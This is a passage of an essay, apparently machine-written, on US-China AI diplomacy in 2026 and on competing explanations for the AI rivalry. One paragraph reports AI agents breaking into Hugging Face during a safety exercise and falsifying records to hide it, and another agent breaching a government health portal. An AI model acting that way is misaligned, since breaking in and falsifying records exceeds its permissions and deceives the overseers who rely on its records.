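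China is not a member of the G7. It was also absent from the list of topics from DeepMind's 2016 briefing and from Clark's testimony, but those proposals did not say which country should lead the work on standards, and the Partnership on AI had recruited Baidu. If the United States led a coalition, China's place in it would depend partly on the government that was restricting its chip supply. Leaving China out might encourage a race, as it might have under Page Hedley's 2017 proposal for a coalition of laboratories.

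### The US-China dialogue resumes

The United States and China had meanwhile returned to direct talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that at a summit in Beijing in May they agreed to hold a new round. Former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington useful information about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government can therefore seek talks for competitive reasons, and Beijing could hope to learn just as much about the United States.

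The talks began in September as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called them the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held official talks on AI in Geneva two years earlier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the new talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Both were far more senior than the officials in Geneva, but they also negotiated over tariffs, so either side could trade AI safety for a concession elsewhere.

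On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Trump preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's text still referred to AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which otherwise match closely. The US promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised it "in November 2026".

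The announcement of a US-China communication channel for AI incidents left out important details. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the channel had no starting date. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other.

### What an incident channel would need

Recent accidents had given both governments a practical reason to want a channel. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying records. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both cases and reports several experts' views on what the channel might do.

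If an American company's AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick explanation from Washington could prevent that, but only if American officials knew what had happened. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

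The government receiving the warning would also have to believe the explanation. A state that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. Triolo thought the channel could still be useful when relations were tense, if the two sides found a way to protect sensitive information.

An incident channel does not require either country to slow its AI development or admit inspectors. It is easy to set up, but a government could be reluctant to use it, because doing so would mean revealing that one of its leading companies had lost control of a system. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, suggested that September's modest results might be close to the most that current relations allow. Deeper cooperation was difficult because China was close enough to the United States in AI to think it could catch up.

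### Shenzhen and the promise on military AI

Before Trump's next trip to China, Bessent set out more detailed aims for the dialogue. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted the two sides to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the direct channel. Sharing test methods would go beyond agreeing on principles.

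On 16 November the Commerce Department introduced new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers use remotely. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured some minimum limits. When the interviewer asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's Hong Kong news report *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026).

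Bessent reported the most specific result on television on 20 November, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the same interview, covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no contradiction, because he considered competition unrelated to a rule that both sides accepted.

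The promise is broader than the one Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons, but there is less evidence for it. No written statement from the meeting included this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have made a general remark sound more definite than it was.

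Even a written version would need to define "involved". A commander might approve a whole operation and let software choose hundreds of targets, or might have to confirm each strike. Both would satisfy Bessent's wording, but only confirming each strike would give a person a chance to stop a particular mistake. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two countries defined which decisions humans must make. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

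The promise would also probably change little. A 2012 Pentagon directive already called for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and both countries had endorsed the 2019 UN principles, under which people remain responsible for autonomous weapons.

### Calls for limits, and the November exchange

By then, many people in the United States were asking for much stronger limits. Employees of AI companies had joined the debate with an open letter in July, and in September Amodei had asked the government to help laboratories cooperate on safety. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than them. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

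Trump's position was less clear. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology but also saying that people had to watch it carefully. After Shenzhen he told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on reasonable rules, according to 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. He could reject an international regulator and still accept an agreement with China alone, but he had not said what that agreement would contain.

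The two governments scheduled the next AI exchange for 27 November. Three days before it, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese news site Caixin, that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This would have moved the dialogue closer to preventing accidents, whereas the incident channel would deal with them afterwards.

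By early December there seemed to be no public report of what the exchange had produced, or even that it had taken place. The two sides may still have met, since officials can hold such talks without announcing them.

The trade quarrel was much easier to follow. On 30 November, American departments warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that the ministry complained about the new limits on remote computing, planned restrictions on American investment, and sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, which it said had no factual basis.

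Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue had grown out of the trade talks, so a breakdown in those talks over tariffs or rare minerals could end the dialogue even if neither government's view of the dangers of AI had changed.

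## Why cooperation gave way to rivalry: the explanations compared

By the end of 2026, the American and Chinese governments were discussing AI safety in the middle of a trade dispute. There are five main explanations for the rivalry, and each suggests a different remedy. For example, politicians can choose better words if careless language created the rivalry, but that will achieve little if the two countries want incompatible things. Several explanations may be partly right, and one that explains the rivalry between companies may not explain the one between states.

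### The framing made itself true

Verity Harding argues that the language of an arms race helped to create one. She told Khalili that while she was at DeepMind, she began to notice the idea that AI was "more of a civilizational battle" between the West and China. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes her as saying that when leaders think they are in a life-or-death race, their only rule becomes "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". Nobody knows where the finish line is, so they never reach a point where they can stop.

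A bank run works in much the same way. Depositors who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail take out their money, and the withdrawals make it fail.

AI Impacts, a research group, points out that many people building AI very fast does not mean that speed is each person's best selfish strategy. Governments and companies that assume it does may cause serious harm to others in order to win. They may also give up on negotiating because they assume nothing could persuade their rivals to slow down.

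The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) summarises an anthology of essays on this theme collected by Harding's Cambridge project. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, describes how domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real geopolitical need can. Two envoys for the Paris summit, Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, want policymakers to drop the idea of a race and concentrate on practical results. Martha Lane Fox, a technology entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, cites aviation as an industry where shared safety standards support innovation. Roy Austin of Howard University warns of a race to the bottom on civil rights. Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, worries that middle-sized powers will lose influence if they are complacent about new technology.

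Most of these essays are about the harm that race language does, not whether it caused the rivalry. Freedman's essay comes closest to explaining the change, and the domestic pressures he describes involve more than language. Harding herself accepts that countries will compete over AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned about race rhetoric with Stephen Cave in 2018, went further in his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", writing that the story of a US-China race "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He argues that nobody can race alone, and that the strong version of this story comes almost entirely from the West. He thinks the companies actually racing to build AGI are mostly American and are racing one another. MINT Lab's literature review *AI in War and by the Military* summarises his fear that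 the story will come true by giving people an excuse to neglect safety and rush AI into military use.

Harding and Ó hÉigeartaigh make slightly different claims. She told BCG Henderson Institute that "we're making it true by using the analogy". He thought the narrative was still largely fiction eight years after Americans began telling it. If both are right, the narrative has changed American policy much more than it has changed Chinese aims. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the Chinese response as still to come, warning that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

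There is a little direct evidence of an effect inside China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its plan for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it describes the mechanism Harding's theory depends on, in which one side's language weakens the people on the other side who want restraint.

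The main reply is that governments respond more to their rivals' actions than to their rivals' metaphors. Beijing would have objected to losing access to advanced chips whatever Washington called the policy. The share of American AI articles that used competition language also stayed roughly level between 2012 and 2020, while American measures against China became much harsher. A few officials may still have taken the idea more seriously than newspaper readers did.

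### Is China racing to build AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument depends on what China is trying to do. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, report that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon, and that its top leaders have not made AGI a national target. They found no sign of a large state project to build AGI. Beijing wants AI mainly to make the economy more productive and less dependent on cheap exports.

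Transformer adds that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that the country will explore its "development paths". The government has not tried to centralize control of the country's computing power, as a large state project would require. China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds much less dramatic.

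Local subsidies are also what a government would offer if it wanted ordinary businesses to use AI. Lawfare describes vouchers that help companies pay for computing. A development zone in Beijing issues 100 million yuan of them a year and covers 30 per cent of a company's costs, while Hangzhou's programme spends 250 million yuan a year. Together the two programmes spend only about $50 million a year, spread over many companies.

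These accounts are less independent than they look, because Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote "The Most Dangerous Fiction" and co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the research behind Transformer's article. But specialists at the Carnegie Endowment and Brookings, whom Transformer interviewed or quoted, reach similar conclusions.

Others think China is racing, or that the United States should assume so. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders, for security reasons, to avoid travelling to the United States.

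Each of these facts has another explanation. A bank can finance an AI industry even if there is no crash programme to build AGI, and a government may protect its researchers because they are valuable for many purposes. Company ambitions are better evidence, but Zhipu AI had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. A secret state project is possible, but it would need many advanced chips, which are hard to buy and hide.

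The shortage of chips complicates the argument, however. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to commit everything to scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. China's restraint may therefore reflect limited resources rather than its leaders' preferences. A supporter of export controls could cite the lack of a Chinese AGI race as evidence that the controls work.

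Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the AI+ plan closely matches how the Communist Party imagined the technology six years earlier, before the chip controls of October 2022. So the chip shortage probably did not create China's focus on practical uses, though it may help preserve that focus.

China can also be a serious competitor without racing to AGI. Paul Scharre, interviewed by Rodriguez, describes an "adoption competition" between armed forces to make good use of AI. Lawfare objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line like the one in the space race. If AI superiority brings only marginal benefits, a government should weigh them against the risks as it would for any other technology.

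*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubted that a race to AGI had begun. Public evidence up to the spring of 2026 supports this view in the case of the Chinese state, but it is much weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if they had plenty of chips or became convinced that AGI was close.

### Companies gained from the framing

Harding told Khalili that the change had two causes. One was a sincere belief that the technology would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so democracies should control it. The other was that opponents of regulation used China as a "bogeyman". She also holds the major laboratories partly responsible, because talk of an arms race gives them power by implying that only they have the answer.

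The journalist Garrison Lovely puts profit at the centre of his book *Obsolete: The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us* (2026). According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he treats the threat of human obsolescence as a problem of political economy, or of who holds power and who gains from it. An extract on the book's website describes a "tiny group of people", backed by very rich organisations, who are trying to make humanity obsolete. In another extract, published by AI Frontiers as "The AI Arms Race Is Not Inevitable. It's Just Profitable.", Lovely argues that it is entirely possible to stop the race to AGI but that business interests stand in the way.

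If he is right, correcting mistakes about China won't be enough, because people who profit from the story will keep telling it.

Companies have clearly used the argument. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran similar advertisements in 2025 against what its chief executive called a patchwork of state laws. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission to the White House.

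Politicians of both parties repeat the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, who said at the same hearing that America should beat or "win against" China. Altman, who testified there, asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". Capelouto (2026) reports in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that by May 2026 people were using China as an argument against local opposition to data centres.

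Defence contractors had an even more direct interest. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. But companies can benefit from a policy without having caused it. California's governor did veto SB 1047, for example, but he objected that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

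The companies also wanted different things. Anthropic cited the contest with China as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia said America would win by selling its technology to the world. The main American measures between 2018 and 2022 also cost American companies sales, whereas companies designing policy to make money would likely have chosen subsidies and light regulation. A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted tighter export controls. Profit therefore better explains how companies used the rivalry than why the government began restricting trade.

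Some companies' warnings about China also have a factual basis. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) describes an OpenAI report on influence operations linked to China that targeted American arguments over AI. OpenAI has an interest in discrediting opposition to data centres, but that doesn't make its findings wrong. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, went further and treated a Senate panel on AI safety as the culmination of an influence campaign. Xue, an adviser to China's State Council who spoke on the panel, had called the AI race "an inaccurate narrative". His government role is a reason to check that claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

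### The two states' interests conflicted

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the best-known case for democratic leadership in AI. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a group of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to the chips and equipment needed to build it. They would use the resulting military advantage to deter opponents and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported their aims. Amodei feared that if China built powerful AI first, it could overtake the democracies economically and militarily.

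At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". According to the summary in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), he and Demis Hassabis agreed that rivalry between countries was preventing a coordinated slowdown. Amodei argued that if China could not get the chips, the contest would be mainly between companies such as his and Hassabis's, which could manage it more cooperatively. He also said it would be better for the world if AGI took as long as Hassabis expected.

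Amodei therefore presents restrictions on China as a way to make cooperation possible among the remaining competitors. This is consistent with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a race is safer with fewer teams and a larger lead. But the approach would work only if China stayed far behind and its leaders accepted that. Amodei also has a commercial interest in restricting potential competitors, though he had similar worries about safety before he co-founded Anthropic.

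The historian Niall Ferguson sees AI as part of a wider conflict. He wrote in *The New York Times* in December 2019 that a new cold war with China had already begun. If he was right, AI may have been just one of the things the United States and China would have fought over anyway.

He and Heeks reviewed academic and policy writing on an "AI cold war" and found that its main driver was securitisation, the treatment of a subject as a matter of national security. Officials and commentators treated AI this way because it can serve both civilian and military purposes. Some of the people who shaped American policy feared AI itself. Transformer, citing WIRED, names Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, the former Oxford researcher on Schmidt's commission, as important in the work that led to the chip controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two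 of the research centres that influenced the Biden administration. (Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its own main funder.) This evidence supports Harding's view that some of the people behind the change sincerely thought the technology was dangerous.

A common argument for racing is that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive military advantage. One objection is that, if that is true, racing is dangerous, because a country that was losing would have a strong reason to attack before its rival finished. According to MINT Lab's summary of their 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that an attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence would invite sabotage, and perhaps strikes on data centres. In January 2025, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

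The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for never mentioning the United Nations when he discusses the dangers. It argues that Americans increasingly treat international law as if it had no force, and that this helps to weaken it.

It is also uncertain how far the two countries' interests conflict. The Perry World House collection considered whether AGI would upset the balance between nuclear powers or mainly give more people destructive abilities. In the first case, each government has good reason to fear the other's progress. In the second, both have reason to fear terrorists and criminals and would benefit from working together.

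### Money and commercial pressure after ChatGPT

ChatGPT gave the leading laboratories a large market to compete for. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) that a few companies are now in a nearly zero-sum contest for market share. She thinks people wrongly assume that countries are in the same kind of contest. A company that wins a customer may take it from a rival, but German hospitals are no worse off if French hospitals use AI well. Coyle compares AI to electricity, which made many countries richer.

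Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, found that laboratories and their investors had once written mostly about safety and benefits for all humanity, but over the previous two years had increasingly described AI development as a zero-sum game. The timing of this change fits the arrival of ChatGPT.

AI's cost may have connected the commercial contest to the national one. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that companies chose the most expensive way to build AI by relying on ever larger models, which require many data centres and huge amounts of electricity. Governments can speed up permits and power supplies, so companies that need this help have a good reason to describe their projects as national priorities. AI Now cites DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that other methods exist. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 per cent in a day when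 investors realised what R1 could do with fewer resources.

Harding agrees that the speed and amount of investment had an effect, but told Khalili that money alone could not explain what had happened. Aircraft makers and airlines also compete for large sums, but they still follow common safety rules because regulators enforce them. Askell and colleagues made a similar argument about AI in 2019. Commercial pressure is therefore most dangerous where regulation is weak, and companies have used the China argument to help keep AI regulation weak.

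### There was little cooperation to lose

There may never have been much cooperation to collapse. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a study of ethical guidelines published two months before the OECD adopted its principles, concluded that "in concrete practice, an AI race has long since established itself", whatever people said in public. Constant comparisons between China, the United States and Europe had made the fear of falling behind an important motive for research.

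The early agreements fit this explanation because they required their signatories to give up almost nothing. Governments could sign them and keep competing, as the G20's members did, so none had to withdraw as rivalry grew.

One good reply is that researchers cooperated in ways that no treaty recorded. American and Chinese scientists wrote thousands of papers together, and students moved between their laboratories. These contacts were valuable, and political pressure damaged some of them. The other good reply is that a weak agreement may lead to a stronger one, as the UN climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol. Harding compares cooperation to a muscle that withers without use. By that reasoning, the main loss was the chance to build deeper cooperation, which nobody can measure.

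The lack of strong agreements helps explain why so little restrained rivalry, but it does not explain why governments and companies became more hostile.

### Testing the explanations by date

Harding named ChatGPT, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as triggers of the change, but all three came too late to have caused the American measures of 2018 and 2019. The United States imposed its tariffs and passed its export law in 2018, and it put Huawei and SenseTime on the Entity List in 2019. Harding also described the three events as happening at the same time, though they were spread over almost three years. Covid-19 closed borders in early 2020, Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and ChatGPT appeared that November.

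The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have made the rivalry worse. In May 2020, during the pandemic, the United States cited the threat from China when it joined the Global Partnership on AI, and barred some Chinese graduate students from entering the country. After the invasion, Washington and its allies cut off most of Russia's supply of advanced chips, which gave officials experience with broad technology controls a few months before they applied such controls to China. ChatGPT came out too late to explain even the October 2022 chip rule. But Harding was partly explaining how the arms race became "accepted wisdom", and ChatGPT helps explain why so many people began to pay attention.

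| Explanation | When the change should appear | What the dates show |
|---|---|---|
| The framing made itself true | Race talk first, then hostile measures and a Chinese response | Talk spread in 2017 and measures followed in 2018, but China had a chip fund in 2014 and military-civil fusion in 2015 |
| Companies gained | When companies faced regulation or wanted public money | Zuckerberg used the argument in 2018 and opponents of SB 1047 in 2024, but many early measures cost companies sales |
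| States' interests conflicted | Across trade and security, before most people used advanced AI | Tariffs in 2018, Huawei in 2019, chip controls in October 2022 |
| Commercial pressure after ChatGPT | From late 2022, first in how companies behaved | Releases sped up in 2023, but OpenAI and DeepMind were rivals from 2015 |
| Little cooperation to lose | No sharp break, with friendly texts and rivalry side by side | Both were present from 2015 onwards |

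Dates can rule out a cause more easily than they can establish one. Race talk came before the American measures, as Harding's theory requires, but growing mistrust between the two countries could have produced both. Officials justified the tariffs and the listing of Huawei with complaints about trade, stolen technology and sanctions, not a race to AGI. This suggests that the United States would have restricted some Chinese technology companies even if nobody had described AI as an arms race.

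The framing may have mattered more for how far the controls went. Transformer reports that fear of AGI was one motive for the Biden administration's policy, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a winner-takes-all view that "seized Washington" as AGI came to seem achievable much sooner. A government that expected only gradual economic competition would have had less reason to seek the largest possible lead in chips. But the official reasons for the 2022 rule were weapons and surveillance, so the influence of fears about AGI is hard to separate from that of older security concerns.

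Before ChatGPT, people also commonly cited China as a reason for haste. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (September 2022) quotes AI Now's observation that people often justified "beating" China by assuming that American AI would have better values.

The Trump administration that took office in 2025 was more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor, but it kept the language of a race and changed what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the administration's chief AI adviser, thought the United States would win if the world ran on American technology, so selling chips to China could now count as progress. Fear of a Chinese AGI had been one of the main justifications for the race story, and if the story had depended on that fear, it should have weakened under the new administration.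 Its survival is easier to understand if the story was also useful to companies, or if the rivalry between the two countries had never been mainly about AGI.
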